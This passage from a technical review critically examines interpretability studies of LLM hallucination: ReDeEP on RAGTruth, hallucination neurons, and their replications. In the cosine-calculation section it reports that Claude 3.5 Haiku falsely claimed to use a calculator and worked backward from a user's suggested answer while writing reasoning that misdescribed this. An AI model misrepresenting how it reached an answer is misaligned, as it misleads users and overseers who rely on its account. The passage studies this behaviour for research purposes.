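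A direct test would connect their internal labels to the behavioural ones. Researchers would label each error with the logit lens under one ParaRel template, then ask for the same fact with the other templates. If the labels are right, the model should give the correct answer much more often for wrong-selection errors than for missing-knowledge errors. Rates of 60% and 5%, for example, would mean that the internal labels had predicted answers the model hadn't yet given. Rates of 30% and 25% would suggest that the logit lens separates the errors by something other than knowledge.

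### Ignoring the document

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Even when a document is accurate, the model can still contradict it or add claims it doesn't contain. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) attributes these errors to attention heads that copy from the document contributing too little to the answer, and feed-forward layers that hold stored knowledge contributing too much.

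They measured the two sides in Llama-2-7B with two scores, each averaged over the tokens of an answer:

- **External context score.** For one attention head, take the 10% of document tokens to which it gives the most weight. Average their last-layer activations and calculate the cosine with the activations of the token that the model is producing.
- **Parametric knowledge score.** For one feed-forward layer, use the logit lens to get a next-token distribution just before and just after the layer. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is 0 if the layer changes nothing and grows as they move apart.

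The knowledge score and the context score are both indirect measures, and Sun and colleagues call them "intuitive proxies". A layer gets a high knowledge score for any large change to the prediction, including one that strengthens a word from the document. A high context score shows that the answer resembles the text a head attended to, but another head could have done the copying.

On the human-labelled answers in RAGTruth's training set, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had a higher context score for supported answers than for hallucinated ones. Later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores for hallucinated answers. Heads more closely related to hallucination also tended to have weights that suggest copying, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46. The researchers concluded that heads sometimes fail to attend to the relevant text, but that more often they do attend to it and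 the model loses the information while generating the answer.

They also added noise to the attention of copying heads and amplified the knowledge layers. Both edits lowered the probability of supported answers more than the same edits to other heads and layers did, so these components affect whether a model produces supported text. That is hardly surprising for heads chosen because they copy, and it doesn't show that they failed when the unedited model hallucinated.

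A second intervention comes closer to testing the explanation. The researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the knowledge layers whenever a running hallucination score passed a threshold. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers, it rated the edited models somewhat more truthful than the unedited ones. Applying the same edit to randomly chosen heads and layers would help show whether the improvement depended on which ones were edited.

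The detector, also called ReDeEP, adds up the knowledge scores of the selected layers and subtracts the context scores of the selected heads, with one weight for each set of scores. For Llama-2-7B, its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.733 when it scored individual tokens and 0.746 when it scored longer passages. The second version uses a separate text-embedding model to compare passages, so part of its performance comes from outside the model under study. *SEReDeEP* (2025) adopted the explanation and built another detector on it.

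### The 2025 retest

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) noticed that RAGTruth mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data (JSON). Models hallucinate far more in the business descriptions, so the researchers tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It scored 0.712 for Llama-2-7B.

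That score follows from the mix of tasks. In the test set, the hallucination rates work out at 82% for business descriptions, 35% for questions and 34% for summaries. With equal numbers from each task, the rule flags 54% of the hallucinated answers and 12% of the supported ones, so its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71. A detector based on activations could easily follow the same rule, because a linear probe identified the JSON task perfectly. The prompt reveals the task, so the 0.71 is hard to reconcile with Rathmayr and colleagues' control on RAGTruth, in which a probe on the prompt alone scored 0.52.

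The table gives AUROCs for Llama-2-7B. The ReDeEP column uses the token-by-token version. SQuAD is a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages, and Llama-3-70B labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers.

| Test answers | Flag business descriptions | ReDeEP | SAPLMA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, all tasks | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Business descriptions only | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
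| Questions only | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Summaries only | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD, built on RAGTruth | – | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SQuAD, built on SQuAD | – | 0.52 | – | 0.69 |

Most of ReDeEP's apparent ability to detect hallucinations disappears within a single task. Its scores show a similar drop for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, from 0.82 and 0.75 on all tasks combined to between 0.51 and 0.67 on single tasks. A plain logistic regression on one layer's activations scored higher than ReDeEP on all three tasks for Llama-2-7B. For Llama-3-8B, logistic regression scored much higher on question answering (0.88 against 0.60), but ReDeEP scored higher when the tasks were combined (0.75 against 0.70).

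No detector built on RAGTruth worked well on SQuAD. In the other direction, logistic regression trained on SQuAD scored 0.45 on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B and 0.54 with Llama-3-8B. Dubanowska and colleagues didn't run ReDeEP in that direction. ReDeEP's SQuAD score is 0.516 in both of their tables, one for detectors built on RAGTruth and one for detectors built on SQuAD, so it's unclear whether anyone retuned it. Tuning can change its score a lot. On Dolly, another collection of questions with documents, ReDeEP scored 0.62 for Llama-3-8B with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

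The simple classifiers may have failed less badly than their AUROCs suggest, because those AUROCs appear to have been calculated from yes-or-no predictions rather than scores. One classifier, which used sparse-autoencoder features, caught 41 of 52 hallucinations on RAGTruth questions and wrongly flagged 36 of 98 supported answers. Those counts give exactly its reported AUROC of 0.711. When trained on questions and tested on business descriptions, it flagged everything and got exactly 0.5. It could still have given false answers higher scores than supported ones, which an AUROC calculated from those scores would detect. The logistic regression's figures follow the same pattern, but ReDeEP's don't, so this doesn't explain ReDeEP's poor transfer. The change from human labels to an automatic judge could also account for part of the drop.

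### Whether the retest refutes the mechanism

The retest shows that ReDeEP's overall score on RAGTruth does not demonstrate skill at detecting hallucination, and it seriously weakens the correlational evidence for the explanation. If hallucinated answers come mostly from the JSON task, anything peculiar to that task will correlate with hallucination. For example, tokens from a JSON record may resemble ordinary prose less than tokens from a news story do, whether or not the answer describes the record accurately. That would lower the context score of nearly every head, and 98% of the heads did score lower for hallucinated answers. If a particular set of copying heads were responsible, the lower scores should be more concentrated in those heads.

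The score of 0.40 on business descriptions means that supported answers tended to look more like hallucinations than unsupported ones did. But that group had only about 27 supported answers, so chance could explain the result.

The mechanism may still operate. Dubanowska and colleagues didn't repeat the interventions, and ReDeEP scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on questions alone for all three models, which is modest but better than guessing. PARALLAX's poor results on RAGTruth are also inconclusive because it used so few answers for training.

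A fair test would compare supported and hallucinated answers within one question-answering task. Researchers would check that the copying heads differ more between the two than other heads do, then strengthen those heads in answers where the model hallucinated on its own. The account predicts that unsupported claims will become rarer and that text from the document will replace them. If stored knowledge is overriding the document, hallucinations should also be common when an accurate document contradicts what the model learned in training, and rare when the document describes an invented company that the model has stored nothing about. If the model invents details equally often in both cases, it must be getting them some other way.

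### A calculation that the model didn't visibly perform

A model can also hallucinate about how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to solve a problem that required cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly. The model wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none, and gave a value. The trace of its features showed what looked like a guess, with no calculation. In a problem used for comparison, which involved the square root of 0.64, the trace showed the model working out the square root of 64, as it said it did in its written steps.

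A trace that shows no calculation is weak evidence that the model did none, because the method misses some of what the model computes. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a guess that uses statistical knowledge. For random angles, about 29% of cosines lie within 0.1 of either 1 or −1, while only 6% lie between −0.1 and 0.1. A model that had learned this distribution would guess better than chance without calculating the cosine.

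Researchers could get better evidence from the model's behaviour by asking it for the cosines of several hundred large numbers and comparing its answers with the true values. If the model is only guessing, its answers should not correlate with the true values, even if they cluster near 1 and −1. A clear correlation would mean that the model performs some calculation that the trace doesn't show.

### Turning the hint into a test

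In another version of the problem, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The solution required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. According to the trace, the model worked backwards from the user's answer, with features for the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 activating a feature for 4/5 = 0.8, which raised the score of "8". Suppressing these features made the model less likely to write 0.8.

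The original answer alone couldn't show whether the model calculated the cosine or worked backwards from the user's hint. With the angle in radians, cos(23423) is 0.755, so a model that calculated it and rounded to one decimal place would also have written 0.8. The two explanations predict different answers only when the hint changes. If the user claims to have got 3, a model that works backwards should write 0.6, while a model that calculates should still write 0.8.

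Lindsey and colleagues varied the hint, and the model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, the model got 8 for the square root of 64 every time and ended with the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This is the clearest successful prediction among the explanations covered here. It came from an account of the model's internals, it concerned answers the model hadn't yet given, and anyone could check it without access to activations.

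The test shows that the hint determines the result, but not that the model divides the hint by 5 to get the cosine. The model could instead write an arbitrary cosine and adjust the last step to match the hint. The cosine it writes would distinguish these explanations, since only working backward predicts 0.6 for a hint of 3 and 0.2 for a hint of 1. The suppression experiments support working backward for the original hint.

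The researchers chose an artificial problem and already suspected what they would find. They also couldn't explain why the model attended to the hint, because their method takes the attention patterns as given. Repeating the test with several hundred different calculations would show how often models work backwards from a hint and whether the same features are involved.

### Distributional Semantics Tracing

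Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, offer a more general explanation, in which the meaning that fits the context competes with a strong but irrelevant association. One of their prompts describes someone in a forest who sees a trunk and asks whether the trunk is a car part. A model that answers "yes" has followed the association between trunks and cars instead of the one between forests and trees.

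Their method combines several existing techniques, including the logit lens, patching and sparse autoencoders, to draw a network of concepts for each layer, with a strength for each link. From the final layer's network they calculate

strength ratio = (total strength of correct links) / (total strength of all active links)

If the link to trees has a strength of 3 and the link to cars a strength of 1, the ratio is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. The reported correlation between a model's average ratio and its hallucination rate is −0.863.

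This correlation is a weaker test of the explanation than it seems. The researchers themselves say that link strengths in the final layer shape the probabilities of the possible answers, so a low ratio there is close to another measure of how much the model favours the wrong answer. Deciding which links count as correct also requires knowing the right answer. The evidence would be stronger if the ratio from an early layer predicted errors on new prompts better than the model's output probabilities did.

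They also describe a "commitment layer" after which the error is irreversible. In one example from Qwen 3, a wrong sense of a word began to compete with the correct one at layer 15 and was dominant by layer 28. But this doesn't show that the error couldn't be reversed. To test that, researchers would have to insert the correct meaning at layers before and after the supposed commitment layer. They would also have to do the same in runs where the model was right, because any edit near the end of a network has fewer layers left in which to take effect.

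Bhatia and colleagues scored their explanations with their own metric to show that they are faithful to the model. On one benchmark, using four models of at most about 1 billion parameters, their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the best single alternative. It also scored highest on a second benchmark with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. They say that they validated the metric against human judgments, with a correlation of 0.92, but according to the appendix, that figure comes from five language models told to act as human experts, and the human study was small and informal. The judges saw the prompt, the answer and the explanation, but no activations. They could therefore assess whether an explanation was plausible, but not whether it described what happened inside the model.

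The metric also gives a higher score to an explanation whose logic leads to the correct conclusion, although a faithful explanation of an error should lead to the error. The researchers cite close agreement with the model's written reasoning as support, but in the cosine example the written reasoning misdescribed the calculation.

Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the two competing pathways causally and call their view a "testable hypothesis". The kind of test that worked for the hint could work here too. In another of their examples, a model asked about the businessman Elon Ganor answers "Musk", supposedly because "Elon" and "tech" activate the more famous name. Researchers could record the link strengths for a few hundred such questions, predict which errors would disappear if the question gave only the surname, and then ask the shorter questions.

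## The case of hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues claim that H-neurons, which make up fewer than one in a thousand of a model's feed-forward neurons, are enough to predict its false answers. They also argue that these neurons make the model too willing to comply with requests. Within a year of their paper, other researchers had tested whether the neurons predict false answers, whether they cause them, whether the choice of neurons is unique, and whether the results carry over to other kinds of question.

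### Scoring and selecting neurons

Gao and colleagues asked each model TriviaQA questions, repeating each question ten times at temperature 1.0. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered incorrectly without refusing. In this set, missing knowledge and false answers always occur together. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer, such as "Roy Keane" in a longer sentence.

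For each neuron and token they calculated a score called CETT:

CETT = (length of what the neuron adds) / (length of what its whole feed-forward layer adds)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.4 and its fixed list of numbers has length 1.5. Its contribution has length 0.6, so if the layer's total output has length 12, the score is 0.05. The score ignores direction, so a neuron that pushes towards the right answer can score the same as one that pushes away from it. The score also depends on the rest of the layer, and would double if the total length fell to 6 while the neuron's contribution stayed the same. A high score during a false answer could therefore mean that the neuron was more active, or that the other neurons contributed less, as they might when recall fails.

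They averaged the scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens, so each response supplied two training examples. Only the answer tokens of false responses got the label 1. Everything else got 0, so that the classifier wouldn't select neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact or produces text. (The paper's equation gives the label 1 to correct answers, but this contradicts the text and is presumably a misprint.) The classifier was a logistic regression that minimised

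prediction error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_D|)

with one weight w for each of the D neurons. The second term is called an L1 penalty. It sets most weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them. The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons, because a higher score for one of them raises the predicted chance that the answer is false. By the reported proportions, there were about 35 in Gemma-3-4B, out of 348,160, and about nine in Llama-3.1-8B, out of 458,752.

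They chose λ to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons switched off. The second term protects the model's general ability. But because it influenced which neurons were selected, a small drop in TriviaQA performance when they are switched off isn't independent evidence about them.

### Predicting false answers

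The table gives the percentage of answers that the classifiers sorted correctly. In each pair, the first number is for a classifier trained on H-neurons and the second is for one trained on the same number of random neurons. The test sets contained equal numbers of correct and false answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ (biomedicine) | Invented entities |
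|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

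On the three sets of real questions, classifiers using H-neurons outperformed those using random neurons in every model, by 7 to 20 percentage points. This is good evidence that H-neurons predict hallucination, especially because the classifiers were trained only on TriviaQA.

The results for invented entities are less consistent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier got 43.1% right, which is worse than both random neurons and guessing. The cutoff was set on trivia and may have been wrong for these questions. An AUROC would show whether the classifier still scored fabrications higher than honest responses. For Mistral-7B, the classifier got 91.1% right, only 10 points more than random neurons.

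The classifier could also have achieved its high scores on invented entities by detecting differences in wording rather than falsehood. A truthful response to a question about a non-existent medicine has to decline or object, while a fabrication names a company. Gao and colleagues had no text-only baseline to test for this, since they compared H-neurons only with other neurons.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the procedure with Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used a fixed λ and trained a separate classifier on each dataset. The classifiers for Gemma used only 4 to 9 neurons and had AUROCs of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on Natural Questions. The predictive result therefore replicates, though only weakly on Natural Questions.

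Cavus and colleagues also report that their results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the comparison is between two different quantities. Their "gap" of 0.311 on TriviaQA is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original gap of 0.149 is the accuracy of H-neurons minus the accuracy of random neurons. Random neurons scored 62%, well above guessing, so the original gap uses a higher baseline. Cavus and colleagues attribute the original figures to a different model family, but those figures match the results above for Gemma-3-4B, the model they tested.

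Both studies trained a classifier on TriviaQA alone and applied it to all three sets, and the accuracies from that experiment are easier to compare. Cavus and colleagues weighted correct and false answers equally when computing theirs.

| Test set | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| Natural Questions | 70.7% | 65.3% |

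The replication's results are similar to the original ones, lower on two datasets and higher on the third. The AUROC of 0.97 on BioASQ for the classifier trained on that dataset should also be interpreted cautiously, because the same classifier scored only 0.63 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on Natural Questions. It may have learned something specific to BioASQ, such as how the model words its refusals, which Cavus and colleagues counted as errors.

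### Scaling the neurons and the over-compliance account

To test whether H-neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They expected the neurons to encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy requests even when the result is false or unsafe. On this account, a model invents a manufacturer because the user wants one, and the same neurons should make it give in to users in other ways.

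They measured four kinds of compliance. The first two are accepting the false premises in FalseQA and the misleading documents in FaithEval. The third is sycophancy, scored by how often the model abandons a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user says, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The fourth is compliance with 390 forbidden requests, each inside a prompt meant to bypass the model's safety training, scored by the share of harmful responses.

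Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit, tripling the normal activations raises compliance by about 6 points in the smaller models and 5 in the larger ones. But in the sycophancy test, Gemma-3-4B became more compliant at first and then less so, and some models' compliance fluctuated on false premises and forbidden requests.

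This was a real prediction, because it concerned behaviour that Gao and colleagues hadn't used to select the neurons, and it mostly held. But they describe no random-neuron control for the scaling, although they used one for predicting hallucinations, so general damage to the model could explain part of the result. A damaged model might miss a false premise, abandon a correct answer or lose some of its safety training. But it's unlikely to get better at answering from a document, so the rise on FaithEval is the best evidence that amplification has a more specific effect.

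Linking these behaviours back to hallucination is a bigger problem. The classifier was trained to distinguish correct answers from false ones, and its training data contained no refusals, so the model complied with the request in both groups. Over-compliance would therefore separate the groups only if the model were more compliant when it lacked the fact. A signal of missing knowledge would separate them more directly.

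The evidence about the neurons' origin raises a similar problem. Gao and colleagues found that the classifiers also detected false answers in the base versions of the six models, and that instruction training had changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. They conclude that the neurons emerge in pretraining, where the model is trained to produce a fluent continuation whether or not it has learned the fact. That may be right, but base models haven't been trained to please users, so the result fits a signal of missing knowledge at least as well as it fits over-compliance.

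One could separate the two explanations by scaling the H-neurons' activations on obscure questions and counting correct answers, false answers and refusals. If H-neurons make the model answer when it should decline, suppressing them should turn false answers into refusals. If they only reflect that a fact is missing, suppressing them should have little effect or remove a useful signal.

### The effect on factual answers

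Cavus and colleagues tested suppression on factual questions but counted refusals as errors. They used 500 held-out questions for each condition, with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of answers they marked correct.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| H-neurons switched off | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| H-neurons doubled | 49.0 | 46.7 |
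| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2 | 50.4 |

Switching these neurons off lowered accuracy in both models. Cavus and colleagues treat this as confirmation of a causal effect because switching off random neurons didn't reproduce it. But if these neurons caused false answers, as the name "hallucination neurons" suggests, switching them off should have raised accuracy.

The way they scored refusals may explain this, because accuracy stays the same when a false answer becomes a refusal. Suppose switching off the neurons turned 12 of Gemma's correct answers and 30 of its false ones into refusals. Accuracy would fall by 2.4 points, as reported, even though the model gave 30 fewer false answers. It would fall by the same amount if refusals didn't change and 12 correct answers became false.

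Another possible explanation is how the neurons were selected. Gao and colleagues scaled only neurons with positive weights, whereas Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, so their sets could include neurons that are more active during correct answers. Switching those off might well make a model less accurate. Switching neurons off may also have damaged the models' general capabilities. Cavus and colleagues did not test for this, and they call it the most important gap to fill.

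The comparison with random neurons is also weak. In Gemma, suppressing H-neurons left accuracy 1.0 point lower than suppressing random neurons did, a difference of five questions out of 500. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing H-neurons did, though in the opposite direction.

The reported p-values seem too small for such differences. They come from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed between two conditions. For MedGemma, a difference of 0.9 points on 500 questions is a net change of four or five answers. If exactly five answers changed, all from correct to incorrect, the exact test would give

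p = 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625

and any change in the other direction would make it larger. The reported value is 0.026. A cruder approximation does give 0.025 for five changes in one direction and none in the other, but it isn't reliable for so few changes.

Cavus and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the five seeds, but pooling seems the most likely explanation for the reported p-value. The test would then cover 2,500 answers with a net change of about 22, and roughly 62 losses and 40 gains would produce that p-value. But if the seeds reused the same 500 questions, the answers aren't independent, and the test overstates the evidence. Averaging the results for each question before running the test would avoid this.

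They suggest that their effects are smaller than the original ones partly because they labelled whole responses and used stricter criteria. This can't explain much, since Gao and colleagues were also strict, keeping only questions with ten correct or ten false answers. A more likely explanation is that they used fewer neurons, nine in Gemma compared with about 35 in the original study.

Vaddi and Vaddi found practically no effect when they scaled H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, with 200 questions in each of six domains. Switching the neurons off raised the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 points (p = 0.316), and tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, report a similar contrast in four models on medical questions. A probe detected hallucinations with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86, but steering the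 associated neurons did not reliably control hallucination.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging intervention, which targets invented references. The paper used CETT scores to select separate neurons in Qwen2.5-32B for errors in titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (the identifiers of published papers). Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the author neurons raised correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Refusals can't explain these gains, because correct answers replaced false ones. But each condition covered only about 100 references, so each gain amounts to six or seven references. The targeted interventions also lowered accuracy for years and venues.

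In the control condition, switching off randomly chosen neurons reduced correct titles to 59.9%, although no set contained more than 224 of the model's 1.77 million neurons. Removing so few shouldn't normally do that much harm. Either accuracy varies greatly with small disturbances, in which case a gain of six points could be chance, or something else went wrong in the control. Across the five fields, the advantage of the selected neurons over random ones had a p-value of 0.062.

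### Why an L1 penalty picks arbitrarily among similar neurons

Even if one set of H-neurons predicts and affects false answers, the L1 penalty makes it likely that other sets do the same.

Suppose neurons A and B always have the same score, and the classifier needs a combined weight of 2 to predict false answers well. It could put all the weight on A, put it all on B, or split it equally between them. The predictions would be identical, so the choice depends only on the penalty. The table compares L1 with L2, another common penalty, which sums the squares of the weights.

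| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

L1 has no preference, and the result depends on details of the fitting program. L2 prefers to share the weight.

Real neurons are never quite identical. If A fits the training answers slightly better than B, an L1 classifier tends to give A all the weight and B none. A researcher would then call A a hallucination neuron and B an ordinary one. Replacing a few dozen training answers could reverse these labels. The choice also affects interventions. If both neurons push the model towards a false answer, B will still do so after A is switched off. It's also possible that only B affects the answer, and A's activation merely rises and falls with B's.

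In one of three checks for this problem, Cavus and colleagues measured how closely each of Gemma's selected neurons correlated with any neuron the classifier had left out. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one such neuron. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen neurons would pass the same test. If nearly all would, H-neurons aren't unusual in being strongly correlated with other neurons, although the choice between correlated neurons is still arbitrary.

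Next, they refitted the classifier on five resampled versions of the training data and measured the overlap between each pair of results:

overlap = (neurons in both sets) / (neurons in either set)

The average overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for Natural Questions. For two sets of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means that about six are the same. That is far more than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons, so the procedure finds something consistent. But with slightly different data, about four of the ten "hallucination neurons" would have been different. Vaddi and Vaddi got an average overlap of 0.467 across random seeds in their own models.

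Finally, they replaced the L1 penalty with L2 and took the same number of top-ranked neurons. These included only one of the ten L1 neurons for TriviaQA, two of the eight for BioASQ and none of the four for Natural Questions. L2 spreads the weight over a group of similar neurons, so any one of them can easily drop down the ranking.

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the arbitrariness by combining the two penalties, which makes correlated neurons more likely to be selected together, and by repeating the selection on 20 random halves of the data. They kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of the repetitions. With shuffled labels, no neuron met this threshold. This shows that the selection doesn't depend on one particular sample, but the neurons left out may still carry the same information.

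### How many neurons carry the signal

If many neurons carry the signal, a large enough random set should also detect false answers. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, tested this in three models at the last token of the prompt. They ranked neurons by how much their average contribution differed between questions the model answered correctly and those it answered falsely, then trained classifiers on sets of several thousand. The table gives AUROCs on short factual statements.

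| Information used | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons (average of 50 sets) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Bottom-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Final residual stream | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

Random neurons did slightly better than the top-ranked ones in all three models. The bottom-ranked neurons were close to useless, so not every neuron carries the signal. The random sets probably did better because the top-ranked neurons carry largely the same information, while a random set of thousands includes enough informative neurons of different kinds.

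Selecting neurons by rank helped most when the sets were small. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared sets of 4 to 256 top-ranked neurons with 250 random sets of the same size from the same layers. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size in every model, and the margin was widest for the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, they had an advantage in Mistral for sets of up to 64 neurons and a slight one in Llama for sets of up to 128, but none in Qwen at any size.

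In the original comparison, Gao and colleagues tested about nine selected neurons (H-neurons) in Llama-3.1-8B against about nine random ones. The H-neurons were more accurate, which shows that they sample the signal efficiently, but not that the signal is located in them. To claim that it is, a researcher would need to increase the number of random neurons until they matched the H-neurons' accuracy. If 300 random neurons were enough, the same information must exist in many places.

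A widely spread signal would also explain some of the failed interventions, because switching off nine neurons would remove only a small part of the signal available to the rest of the model. Researchers could test this by switching off whole groups of correlated neurons and comparing the effects with those of switching off other groups of the same size. Cavus and colleagues propose a control of this kind but haven't run it.

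### Transfer across six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi trained a classifier in each of six domains for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested every classifier in every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The gap ranged from 0.16 in Llama to 0.29 in Phi-3.5. The table gives averages over the models for the classifiers trained in each domain and for the one trained on trivia.

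| Domain | What the model had to produce | Classifier trained in the domain | Classifier trained on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | A free answer | 0.86 | – |
| Court decisions | One of five options | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Financial sentiment | One of three labels | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| School science | One of four options | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Moral judgment | One of two labels | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Security flaws in code | One of two labels | 0.59 | 0.51 |

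They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains, perhaps because the model stores each domain's facts separately or reasons about them differently. Individual results are imprecise because the test sets had between 26 and 264 answers. For Llama on financial sentiment, for example, the AUROC is 0.89 in the main results and 0.66 in a robustness check. The averages are much steadier. The neuron score also omits the original score's division by the layer's total output. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap this large in every model.

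The second column of the table shows a more serious problem. Only the trivia questions called for a free-form answer. In the other five domains, the model picked from a fixed list, and many of its mistakes were wrong classifications in which it invented nothing. A classifier can predict such mistakes by detecting which label the model is about to give.

For example, suppose annotators consider 70 of 100 actions wrong and 30 acceptable. A lenient model calls all 30 acceptable actions "acceptable", but also 35 of the wrong ones. All 35 of its errors are then the word "acceptable", compared with 30 of its 65 correct answers. A neuron that is active only when the model answers "acceptable" would have an AUROC of

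1 − 0.5 × (30/65) = 0.77

without detecting anything about falsehood. In another domain, where the errors leaned towards the opposite label, the same kind of neuron could score 0.23.

Vaddi and Vaddi found some results far below 0.5. A classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgments in Nemotron-4B, and one trained on court decisions scored 0.26 on moral judgments in Phi-3.5. They interpret this as evidence that neurons linked to errors in one domain support correct answers in another. The same pattern would appear if the model leaned towards opposite labels in the two domains. A baseline given only the model's chosen label would show how much of the pattern these leanings explain.

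The format may also explain the main exception. Classifiers transferred fairly well between court decisions and school science, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72 on average and 0.87 and 0.85 in Mistral-7B. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains involve structured logical reasoning, but these are also the only two domains with multiple-choice questions.

### Why transfer works between question-answering sets

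When the answer format stays the same, classifiers transfer better. Cavus and colleagues tried all six transfers between TriviaQA, BioASQ and Natural Questions in Gemma 3 4B, and every AUROC was above 0.5:

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| BioASQ | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

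These results are consistent with the six-domain study. Moving from general trivia to biomedicine changes the subject a great deal, but the model still has to produce a short factual answer. Moving from trivia to financial sentiment changes the answer format and the kind of mistake as well as the subject. If separate neurons for each subject were the main reason for failed transfer, transfer to biomedicine should have failed too.

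The selected neurons overlap less than these scores might suggest. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, and TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared one. BioASQ and Natural Questions shared none, yet the classifier trained on Natural Questions scored 0.81 on BioASQ. When many neurons are correlated, two classifiers can use similar signals from entirely different neurons, so the lack of shared neurons is poor evidence for separate mechanisms.

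A few neurons did recur, such as neuron 4,146 in layer 16, which was in Gemma's sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma's set for BioASQ. The two models are closely related, so this overlap is limited evidence of generality across models, but it makes the neuron a sensible one to test individually, which nobody has reported doing.

However, a shared subject isn't enough for a probe to transfer. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream to detect errors in the five parts of a reference. Each probe scored 0.81 to 0.92 on its own part but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, even though the same model wrote all five parts in the same references. An author's name, a year and a DOI are very different sequences of tokens, and that alone may stop a probe trained on one from working on another. TriviaQA asks for many kinds of answer, which could be why classifiers trained on it transfer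 better.

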